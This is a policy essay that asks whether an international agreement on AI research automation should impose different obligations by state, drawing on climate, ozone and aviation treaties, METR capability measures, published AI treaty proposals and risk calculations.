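# Differentiated climate treaty obligations as a model for AI research automation triggers that differ by state

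## What the climate treaties did, and what an AI research trigger is

Most treaties impose the same obligations on every state that joins. The climate treaties are the best-known exception. Since 1992 they have required more of rich industrial states than of poor ones, and lawyers call the resulting duties differentiated obligations. Governments may soon face a similar choice over artificial intelligence, because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. An agreement to govern that change could require reports, inspections or a pause only once the systems reach an agreed milestone. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, would reach that milestone first. Other states would reach it later or never, and the drafters would have to decide whether reaching it should create the same obligations for every state.

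### The three climate treaties

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. Under the convention, every party was to report its emissions and run some programme for limiting them. Industrialised states were also to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the richest of these states were to help pay other countries' costs. Article 3 states the principle behind these differences. Parties should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and accordingly the developed countries "should take the lead in combatting climate change and the adverse effects thereof". This principle, usually abbreviated CBDR, means that every state has some responsibility but the amount varies.

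The article is less clear about why the amount should vary. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, compares the article with the declaration that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro a month later. The declaration gives two reasons for asking more of developed countries: the pressure their societies place on the global environment, and the technology and money they have. Negotiators read the convention more warily because it was to be legally binding. Its Article 3 mentions capabilities but not any greater contribution by developed countries to the harm. The United States also proposed amendments to keep the principle from becoming a general rule of international law.

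In July 2025 the International Court of Justice restored the missing ground through interpretation. Its advisory opinion on climate change lists states' historical and current emissions among the criteria for sharing the burden, along with their present capabilities and national circumstances. But the Court also held that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities creates no new obligations by itself and serves to interpret other rules, so a state that wants a particular difference in obligations still has to get it into a treaty's articles.

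The convention's drafters did that by listing states by name, without a formula for who belonged on each list. Annex I names the industrialised states and former communist ones. Annex II names the richer subset, at that time the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which must also pay. All other states are "non-Annex I" and have no list of their own.

In 1995 the parties agreed that their next treaty would put no new commitments on the non-Annex I states. They adopted that treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, in December 1997, and it took effect in February 2005. It set the Annex I states a joint target of cutting emissions 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and each state negotiated its own share (Stone 2004, *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*). Those shares are listed in Annex B, which matches Annex I except that it adds Croatia, Liechtenstein,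 Monaco and Slovenia and drops Belarus and Turkey. Non-Annex I states took on no limits. Stone describes their part of the "common" responsibility as nominal and mostly a matter of reporting, so he finds the word "common" somewhat misleading. The United States never ratified the protocol. In 2001 President George W. Bush gave its exemption of China and India as one of his reasons for opposing it.

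The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015 and in force since November 2016, has no annexes of this kind. Every party writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and decides how much to promise. It renews the pledge every five years and reports on progress. This arrangement is called pledge and review. Developed countries still have to provide finance and should still lead, but the agreement does not list which countries these are. Paris also adds a clause to the old formula, so that CBDR now applies "in the light of different national circumstances". Differentiation survives, though much of it now comes from what states choose to offer.

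### AI research automation and how to measure it

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, such as writing training code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Governments have a reason to care about this use of AI more than most others, because if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, capabilities may grow too fast for the people responsible for checking them to keep up.

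Automation has no unit comparable to the tonne for emissions. The closest thing to a standard measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

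In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

Doubling every 3.6 months comes to a tenfold increase in a year. If that continued, models would get from 27 hours to a full working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. Even Paris, the quickest of the three climate agreements to take effect, took almost eleven months after adoption, which is enough time for three doublings at METR's rate. Kyoto took more than seven years. Models could therefore pass a threshold before the agreement is in force, even if it looked distant when negotiators set it.

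This measure has weaknesses that matter more in a treaty than in a research report. Succeeding half the time is a low standard of reliability, and horizons at an 80% success rate have been several times shorter, so drafters would have to fix the success rate along with the number of hours. The measure also relies on tasks with checkable answers, which suit AI best, while much research has no answer key. Even a high test score doesn't show how much of a company's research the model actually carries out, or how closely anyone reviews that work. The evidence for that is in the companies' own records of staff time, computing use and code review.

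Developers have written their own thresholds that try to measure the effect directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a generation's worth of improvement (the framework's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's models) in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

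This is a small-scale trigger, with a milestone and a duty, and an international version would have to deal with two of its features. Under the second test, OpenAI would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after being past it for several months. The baseline is also OpenAI's own speed in 2024, so the same rule would take effect at a lower absolute speed for a developer that was slower that year. Kyoto's negotiators knew this difficulty. They measured cuts against 1990 but, as Stone notes, let the former communist economies choose another base year that suited them better.

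### What can differ from state to state

A trigger here is an agreed milestone that activates a duty once someone reaches it. Climate treaty duties mostly apply on set dates instead. Kyoto's limits, for example, applied in 2008–2012 regardless of how the climate had changed by then. Because an AI trigger depends on someone reaching the milestone, its drafters have to specify whose developers count. Each state's duty could begin when its own developers reach the milestone, or every party's duties could begin when the first developer anywhere does.

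An asymmetric trigger is one whose threshold, start date or resulting duty differs by state. These three features are separate from each other and from the support a state receives, but all four are easy to confuse because a change in one often changes another.

The threshold and the start date are the pair most likely to cause confusion. Suppose a leading state's developers are at the frontier and a following state's developers trail by six months, a figure chosen only for illustration. At METR's rate of doubling, horizons roughly triple in six months, so when the leading state's models reach a horizon of 100 hours, the following state's are at about 32. If each state's own models activate its duty, a single threshold of 100 hours looks equal but binds the leading state six months earlier. To bind both on the same day, the drafters would have to give the following state a threshold of about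 32 hours, which would look like discrimination against the weaker party.

A treaty can also set the dates openly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the agreement on substances that destroy the ozone layer, eventually set them for chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. By Stone's account, industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing them in 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, with interim cuts of 50% in 2002 and 85% in 2007. From 2010, every state had the same duty. For AI, the equivalent would be a grace period of, say, a year between the following state reaching the milestone and the start of inspections.

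Duties can instead differ permanently. Under Kyoto, some states had to limit their emissions and others only had to report them. Security treaties also set different duties for states with unequal arsenals, and they do not always favour poor states. Stone's examples include the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which places different obligations on states with and without nuclear weapons, and the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. An AI agreement could likewise require the leading state to pause and the state behind it only to open its largest data centres to inspectors. The naval treaty is in some ways closer to an AI agreement than the climate treaties are, because its parties were rivals and each was giving up something the others feared.

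Support is a payment, or a transfer of technology or expertise, that goes with a duty. The climate convention ties the two together unusually tightly. Its Article 4 states that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver the money and technology. In an AI agreement, a following state could similarly agree to inspection only if it gets access to something in return. It would most want advanced chips, which the United States currently restricts.

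### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are the two states any such agreement would need, and in 2026 they began regular talks on AI. The first dialogue took place during trade consultations in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where he and President Trump agreed to set up a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for notifying each other of serious incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and says the next exchange will take place *by* November. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), says it will be held *in* November.

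The channel is the closest thing the two governments have to a trigger: an incident creates a duty to notify the other side, on the same terms for both. But it lacks a defined milestone. When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the notifications would contain. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

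It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders discussed AI, and Bessent afterwards reported an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement does not concern research automation, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it will work. No public account up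 to early December describes a separate session of the dialogue, any exchange of testing methods, or a text on automated research.

The Shenzhen meeting gives little reason to expect one soon. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

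No government appears to have proposed a trigger that differs by state, so anyone drafting one would have no government text to amend. The American and Chinese statements do not attach any duty to a milestone in AI research, whether the same for every state or different.

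## Deciding whether obligations should differ at all

With no government text to amend, drafters can start from the simplest option, giving every state the same duties. Climate negotiators have offered four reasons to vary them: some states did more to cause the problem, some have more means to deal with it, some still have to grow out of poverty, and some will not join if the terms are equal. People make all four arguments about AI too. They are fairly good reasons for helping some states with the costs of an agreement, but mostly poor reasons for exempting a state from its limits.

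### What states have done and what they can do

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the states that industrialised first caused much of today's warming. By about 2011, developing countries had produced only around a fifth of the industrial carbon dioxide emissions of the previous 150 years. The leaders of India and China refused to cut emissions until the United States and other rich countries did so first.

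AI risk doesn't build up in quite this way. A model trained in 2023 that never caused an accident doesn't make an accident in 2027 more likely just by having existed. But knowledge does build up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability.) At that rate, a developer who reaches the same level two years later needs about a ninth of the computation, largely thanks to other people's research.

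That gives states behind the leaders a fair claim that the leaders should pay for monitoring. It doesn't justify exempting a late arrival from the limit, because the danger depends on what its systems can do, not on who paid for the research behind them. A record of past contributions also wouldn't divide rich states from poor ones the way a record of past emissions does. China would be on it alongside the United States, because it has released several of its leading models for anyone to download and adapt (Stauffacher 2026, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation).

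Present capability fits AI better. It can mean the means to comply, such as money, engineers and inspectors, or the means to do harm. Climate treaties had trouble because a state could have the means to do harm without the means to comply. In the 1990s China was poor but already one of the world's largest emitters. In AI the two mostly go together, because a state needs chips, electricity, data and skilled staff to automate AI research, and a state that has all of these can afford an inspection. Stauffacher counts only a handful of actors with the full set, in the United States, China and Europe. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, makes the same contrast with climate. India, Russia and Brazil all matter as emitters, but he thinks they are unlikely ever to matter as much in AI.

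A trigger removes most of the need for a short list of states with duties, like the one used at Kyoto. An equal emissions limit affects a poor state immediately, because it already has emissions when a climate treaty begins. If an AI duty begins only when a state's own developers reach the milestone, a state with no such developers has no duty, even though the rule is the same for everyone. Exempting that state would change nothing until its developers reached the milestone, and by then it would no longer be incapable.

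Capability still matters for duties that every party takes on at once, such as reporting on large data centres. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that states not usually seen as important to AI could host dangerous work without leading it. India, for example, had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by then. Cloud companies can train a customer's model in whichever country has the data centre, and developers anywhere can modify a powerful model after its release. A host government with no AI regulator would struggle to inspect any of this. The remedy is to supply the inspectors, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report one such suggestion, for regional institutes that would test models for states unable to do so themselves.

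### Growth and membership

The need to develop is a strong argument in climate talks because almost everything a poor country has to build, from power stations to cement works, releases carbon dioxide, so a cap on emissions can come close to a cap on growth. A cap on automated AI research would restrict much less. A hospital, for example, can use today's models without anyone automating the research that produces the next ones. Stauffacher argues that a country gets most of the benefit, at a fraction of the cost, by adapting open models to its own languages, laws, farming and medicine.

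How narrow the cap is depends on where the drafters set it. Most proposals state it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Stauffacher would start binding duties between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which only the largest developers reach. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for anything above 10²² FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

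A university or a mid-sized company in India or Brazil could easily reach the lower limit. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but a following state would have to ask for them. Such a state has little reason to object to Stauffacher's limit on development grounds. It has a real case against MIRI's, but that case supports a higher limit or faster approval, either of which could apply to every state.

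A second version of the development argument applies even under a narrow cap. If automated research turns out to be a large source of growth, a common halt would keep every state at the rank it held when the halt began. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if governments in the Global South came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, and compare this with the earlier belief that moving away from carbon would hold back growth. Exempting following states would address the complaint, but it would let them build the systems the halt is meant to prevent. Sharing the benefits of permitted systems would be safer, but it depends on the leading states keeping their word. Stauffacher warns that many in the Global South think nuclear powers under-delivered on a similar promise to share peaceful technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

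The last reason for differentiation is that lighter duties persuade states to join. Kyoto is mixed evidence for this. Its exemption for developing countries kept China and others in the treaty, but it also helped keep the United States out. According to Perlo, American politicians realised that emissions caps would put their economy at a disadvantage if China could go on burning coal freely. He blames overly optimistic negotiators for failing to account for what Congress would ratify.

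An AI agreement would be more exposed to this problem than Kyoto was. Scholefield and colleagues say their proposed treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, and Scher and colleagues also treat both as essential. Both states are at or near the frontier, and each regards the other as its main competitor. If either were given a lighter limit, the other would probably refuse to take part. The need for both to participate is therefore a reason to give these two states equal limits.

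In a post on states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI expects smaller states to hesitate to join because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity of their own. It proposes that richer parties provide technical assistance and share costs, which would make membership cheaper without loosening anyone's limits.

### What existing proposals would make different

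The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the clearest call for differentiation. It recommends assigning obligations by "development levels, technological capacity, and governance foundation", and cites the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as the relevant experience. It also argues that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence over decisions. The conference is based in Beijing, and most of the writing group came from Chinese research institutes, although one of the project's two leaders is at Cambridge.

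The recommendation is milder than the reference to CBDR suggests. Technologically leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and the people those models affect would have a right to supervise. The report doesn't propose a higher threshold for developing countries or excuse them from stopping dangerous work. Its contributors' warning that a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a global risk is a strong argument against doing either. They call this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. They don't explain how to combine this with responsibilities that vary by development level. The easiest way would be to vary who assesses, reports and pays, but apply the same rule about stopping to all.

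Stauffacher proposes something close to that arrangement. His model is the banking regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards only for banks large enough to endanger the whole system and left the rest to national regulators. For AI, he proposes binding rules for extreme risks above a threshold that combines computation with demonstrated capability. Below it, states would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports and keep full control of matters such as content rules and industrial policy.

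The obligations in the core would "apply identically to American, Chinese, European and open models", which he thinks would make them negotiable between rivals. He doesn't expect most other countries to accept them unless those countries also get access to AI. His proposal therefore sets the same limits for every country but gives some more support than others. Although the limits are worded neutrally, at 10²⁶ FLOP the core would at first apply to companies in very few countries. This inequality is easier to defend than a list of named countries, because any state that builds such a system comes under the same rule without a new negotiation.

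The MIRI draft also sets the same training limits for every party. Scher and colleagues say a halt must cover all countries to be effective, and they write the bans in Article IV as duties of "each Party". But the parties would not have equal control over the agreement. Its Executive Council would initially consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, in any member state, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

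Council members would also fund the regular budget, so the two leading states would initially pay for all of it. This differs greatly from differentiation in climate treaties, since the most powerful states would both pay the most and have the most say. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where AI power lies, and they allow for more council members. A country such as India or Brazil might still object that its laboratories would need permission from two foreign competitors, even though the same numerical limit would apply to those competitors.

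Scholefield and colleagues take the simplest approach. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set one computation threshold, above which public AI safety institutes would audit models and could have development paused if the risk was unacceptable. The earlier proposals they review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and several would reserve the most dangerous work for a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues reject even that exemption. They list sharing the benefits of AI and access to trade as the most promising incentives for joining, so here too the concessions to following states are separate from the limit itself.

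Of these four proposals, only the World Internet Conference's calls for responsibilities to vary by level of development, and even that report doesn't specify a weaker limit for anyone. All four come from researchers or policy organisations, and none has been through a negotiation. The climate convention's drafters also began with a general duty for every party, and much of the differentiation came from bargaining over the details.

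### What one exempt project costs

The usual objection to exemptions from AI rules is that a single careless project could undo everyone else's caution. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman wrote in 2023 (quoted by Abungu and colleagues) that worldwide AI rules can be no better than they are in the country or company that applies them worst. MIRI makes the same point about projects in states that refuse to join. If this is right, climate treaties are a bad guide, because Germany's emission cuts still help even if another country keeps emitting.

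A small calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose that there are three AI projects and that each has some chance of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. If those chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

Suppose an agreement makes two of the projects cut their risk by three-quarters and exempts the third. If three equal emitters faced the same rule, total emissions would fall by half. The risks in the table are invented.

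| Risk of each project at the start | Total risk with no agreement | Total risk with one project exempt | Total risk with all three bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 14.4% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 61.7% | 33.0% |

If each project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risks add up almost exactly as emissions do, because two projects will hardly ever both cause one. Caution by two projects lowers the total risk from 5.9% to 3.0%, about half, and exempting the third leaves the total 1.5 percentage points higher than binding all three would. At 50% each, the same cuts lower the total only from 87.5% to 61.7%, a reduction of less than a third, because in many of the cases where a bound project avoids causing a catastrophe, the exempt one causes one anyway. The exemption then adds nearly 29 percentage points.

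The objection is therefore too strong as people usually state it. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If three equally risky projects accounted for that 10%, each would have a risk of about 3.5%. If two of them cut their risk by three quarters, the total would fall to 5.1%, so their caution would roughly halve it. One project cancels out the others' caution only if its own risk is very high. That is closer to the view in the book behind MIRI's proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Much of the disagreement about exemptions is about how high each project's risk is.

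Assuming that projects fail independently may understate the risk that exemptions add. Developers use similar methods and could all miss the same flaw. In the extreme case, any condition that makes a safer project fail also makes a riskier one fail, so the total risk equals that of the riskiest project. If three projects each had a 2% risk, the total would be 2%, and it would stay at 2% if two of them cut their risk to 0.5%. Exempting the third project would therefore cancel the whole benefit of those cuts, even at this low level of risk.

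Exemptions also add more risk as the exempt project advances. If the exempt project's risk in the first row of the table doubles every year while the other two stay at 0.5%, the total rises from 3.0% to 5.0% after one year and 8.9% after two, well above the 5.9% that the three projects began with. Drafters who exempt a following state because its systems are harmless today are relying on a gap that may close within the life of the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

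Relocation adds to the problem. If one of the two bound projects moved to the exempt state and its risk went back up to 2%, the total in the first row would rise from 3.0% to 4.4% without any new project starting. Factories also move to escape emissions rules, an effect known as leakage, but a steel plant is much harder to move than a research team. MIRI points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a few of them moving could make a large difference to a project elsewhere.

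Drafters should therefore be much more careful about exempting a state from a limit than about relieving it of a cost. If a following state pays no fees, or if foreign inspectors do its monitoring, none of the figures above gets worse. An exemption from the limit is tolerable only while the state's systems pose little risk, and in that period a well-chosen milestone wouldn't activate the limit anyway.

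### How unequal players behave when they share a loss

Equal limits are of little use if unequal states can't agree on them. There are no experiments with governments, but economists and biologists have tested something similar with volunteers playing for real money. In the basic game, six players start with €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they will probably lose it all.

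The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran this game in 2008 with players who all started with the same amount of money. When groups that missed the target had a 90% chance of losing everything, half the groups reached it. At 50%, one group in ten did, and at 10% none did. People cooperated far more when disaster was likely, which is also when an exemption does the most damage.

In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues added rich and poor players and set the chance of loss at 50%, which makes the choice close. A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20, while a player in a group where nobody pays has an even chance of keeping €40, worth €20 on average.

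The experimenters created the inequality by setting each player's contributions for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, three players had to give €4 each round and the other three gave nothing, so the poor players entered the fourth round with €28 and the rich players with €40. In the equal groups, everyone had to give €2 each round. Both kinds of group therefore had €36 in the account when players began choosing their own contributions. Some groups could also announce how much they intended to give, but the announcements were not binding.

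Without announcements, five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal groups reached it. In the successful groups, the rich players tended to signal early that they would give more, and the gap between rich and poor tended to close by the end.

With only ten groups per version, a difference between five successes and two could easily be chance. The evidence that announcements help is a little stronger, with 13 of 20 groups succeeding when players could make them and 7 of 20 when they could not. The useful result for an AI agreement is that inequality did much less damage when players could say in advance what they would do. The experiment is also relevant to past responsibility, because the rich players had gained from the opening rounds while the poor ones lost out, as early industrialisers gained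 from using the atmosphere at others' expense. Groups did better when the rich players made up for those earlier gains.

Milinski ran another version in 2011 with Torsten Röhl and Jochem Marotzke. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* describes it as a simulation of the negotiations at climate conferences. Some groups had only rich players, and others mixed rich and poor. In some games, players also risked losing money if they missed an intermediate target halfway through. According to MaxPlanckForschung's *Ein Ass im Klima-Poker*, rich players gave clearly more in mixed groups than in all-rich ones when they faced possible losses from the middle of the game. Milinski had expected hardly anyone to take this risk seriously because it was only 10%. He suggests that it worried the players who had the most to lose and could most easily afford to prevent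 the loss.

In a 2018 experiment, however, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, poorer participants carried more of the effort than richer ones, sometimes twice as much. Together, the three studies suggest that the rich may pay more if there is an early deadline or a chance to make promises, but that inequality alone won't make them. An agreement that relies on leading states to pay for following ones should therefore put the payments in writing.

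In the games, a euro from a rich player counts for as much as a euro from a poor one, so the rich can always cover a shortfall. With AI, a leading state can't make up for a dangerous project in a following state by being more careful at home, though it can pay for inspectors there. If the two bound projects in the 2% example eliminated their risk altogether, the exempt project would still leave a total of 2%, which is worse than the 1.5% that all three would reach with ordinary caution.

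## Sorting states into groups and moving them later

Even an agreement with equal limits must decide which states pay for inspections and which get help. The environmental treaties have sorted states either by naming them on a list or by measuring something about them. Both methods worked tolerably at first but caused trouble later, when states had changed but were still in their original groups.

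### The 1992 list

The climate convention's drafters borrowed their list of industrialised states from another organisation. According to UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, a guide from the convention's secretariat, the industrialised states in Annex I are those that belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1992.

The OECD admits new members by invitation, so membership depended on diplomacy as well as wealth. According to an MIT guide to the convention's groupings, Mexico is not in Annex I because it joined the OECD late, in 1994. South Korea also joined too late, in 1996. Singapore and the Gulf states have never joined. Sylvie Lemmet, a former French ambassador for the environment, points out in *After Belém, rebuilding Rio* (2026) that some oil producers already had a higher income per head in 1992 than some of the Annex II donors. Turkey was much poorer,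 but it was listed in both annexes because it was a founding member of the OECD.

The choice of former communist states was no more systematic. Annex I includes Russia, Ukraine and Belarus but not Kazakhstan, which had a large coal industry. *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) quotes the environmental policy scholar Joyeeta Gupta, who calls the whole division "amateurish" because it had no clear criteria. Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa also note that the convention has no rule for moving a state once its income or emissions reach a certain level.

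The list has hardly changed since. The annotated text from the United Nations (1992) shows six additions in 1998, which were Liechtenstein, Monaco and four states formed when Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia broke up. Malta followed in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013, both after joining the European Union. Malta had already moved when Castro and colleagues wrote in January 2012 that no state had ever moved between the groups. South Korea and Mexico stayed outside Annex I even after they joined the OECD.

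Meanwhile, by Lemmet's figures, the Annex II donors' share of world output fell from 66% in 1990 to 33% in 2024, and the non-Annex I states' share of greenhouse gas emissions rose from 39% to 70%. Twenty-four countries with no duty to pay were at least as rich per head by 2024 as Greece, the poorest donor, and ten of them were non-Annex I states. Desai (2025), in *Justice in climate cooperation*, counts 20 non-Annex I states above the World Bank's high-income line, which is lower than Greece's income.

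A list of AI powers would probably go out of date much faster. Naming the United States and China would be accurate today, but DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, was founded only in 2023. A list can be a sensible way to start an agreement among a few states that already know each other's position, but it works poorly for states the drafters didn't have in mind.

### Measured criteria in the ozone and aviation agreements

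The Montreal Protocol groups states by both development status and chemical use. UNEP's *Article 5* lets a state delay its duties by ten years if it is a developing country and uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person per year. The state had to meet this test when the protocol took effect for it, or at some time before 1 January 1999. The limit excluded developing countries that were already heavy users. However, the article doesn't define "developing country", so the limit alone doesn't determine which states qualify.

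The 0.3 kilogram limit also applies for as long as a state benefits from the later dates, so a state can't use the lighter terms to become a major consumer. The parties never had to decide when a state had outgrown its group, because the states with later dates eventually had the same duty as the rest. The parties did subdivide the group when they added another family of chemicals in 2016. Most developing countries must freeze their use of these chemicals from 2024, and some may wait until 2028.

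A per-person limit would work badly for AI. Suppose a company builds a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, enough for a serious training run. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has around 11 million people, that would be one chip for every 110 residents. In India or China, it would be one for every 14,000. The data centre could train the same model in any of the three countries, but under a test based on chips per person it would count as large in the UAE and negligible in India or China. Use per person made more sense as a measure for refrigerators and spray cans, because demand for them grows with population.

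The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) instead uses a state's share of international air traffic. It requires airlines to buy credits for part of their emissions from international flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that runs the scheme, sets out the rules in its *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025). Participation was voluntary from 2021 to 2026. From 2027 the scheme covers every state with more than 0.5% of international traffic, measured in tonnes of paying load multiplied by kilometres flown. It also ranks states from largest share to smallest and covers them in that order until they account for 90% of the total.

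The least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer. This brings back the problem with labels, because the United Nations counts Singapore, one of the world's busiest air hubs, as a small island developing state. The scheme covers Singapore's flights only because its government volunteered. ICAO's *CORSIA States for Chapter 3 State Pairs* lists 134 participants as of 2027. They include China, India and Brazil, which the rule brings in for the first time, according to Aslam (2026) in *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem*.

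Unlike a list, a share-based rule can bring in large new participants without a negotiation, as long as the agency keeps the data current. CORSIA loses much of this advantage because it uses traffic figures from 2018 for the whole phase from 2027 to 2035. By the last year, those figures will be 17 years old. The agency's council reviews the scheme every three years and can recommend changes, but the formula does not bring in a state whose traffic has grown since 2018.

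CORSIA does, however, graduate individual airlines automatically. A new airline is exempt for three years, or until its annual emissions pass 0.1% of the 2019 world total if that happens sooner. From the following year it has the same duties as other airlines, and no government has to vote on it. This is a better model for an AI agreement than any of the climate treaties' rules for states.

CORSIA covers a flight route only if the states at both ends are in the scheme, so that all airlines on the route face the same costs. Copying this rule for AI would be dangerous, because a company from one state can rent a data centre in another. If an AI agreement applied only when both states were covered, the company could escape its duties by training in an exempt state. Covering the training when either state has the full duty would avoid this.

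If every developer became ten times more capable in a year, each one's share would stay the same, so a rule based on shares, unlike one based on offsets, would bind no one new. Shares work for dividing the costs of inspection, but a limit on dangerous research has to depend on an absolute level of capability, because a system that can automate research is no safer when a rival's system is more capable.

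### Formulas that no treaty adopted

During the Kyoto negotiations in 1997, Brazil proposed dividing the industrialised states' total cut by their contribution to warming. If state *i* had caused a temperature rise of *T*ᵢ, its share of the cut would be

*T*ᵢ / (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ).

A state responsible for a tenth of the group's warming would make a tenth of the group's cut. Britain, which industrialised early, would have had to make a larger cut than one based on its 1990 emissions. Brazil applied the formula only to industrialised states, but the formula could also cover developing countries as their contribution grew. Negotiators passed the method to the convention's scientific advisers, who studied it for years. Only the proposed fund for clean development survived, and it became a scheme for earning credits by paying for emission cuts in poorer countries.

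The formula is less objective than it looks, because someone has to choose which gases to count, whether to include deforestation and when to start, and those choices can change the result a great deal. Lemmet counts all greenhouse gases and deforestation from 1850 to 2024 and puts the non-Annex I share at 48%, compared with about a fifth for industrial carbon dioxide alone up to 2011. Part of the gap comes from the later end date, but a government could still change its own share substantially by arguing about definitions.

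Researchers in the 2000s designed schemes with several stages. A poor state would start with no limit on its emissions, then slow their growth, and finally make absolute cuts. In one version, a state's stage depended on the sum of its income per head, in thousands of dollars, and its annual emissions per head, in tonnes. A state with $10,000 and 5 tonnes per head would score 15, and would have to move up if the next stage began at 12.

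This method graduates states by formula, which the convention did not do. Its weakness is that the weighting of dollars against tonnes is arbitrary. Counting income in units of $2,000 would reduce the example state's score to 10 and return it to the lighter stage, even though the state had not changed. A large poor country could also stay in a light stage for decades while its total emissions grew very large.

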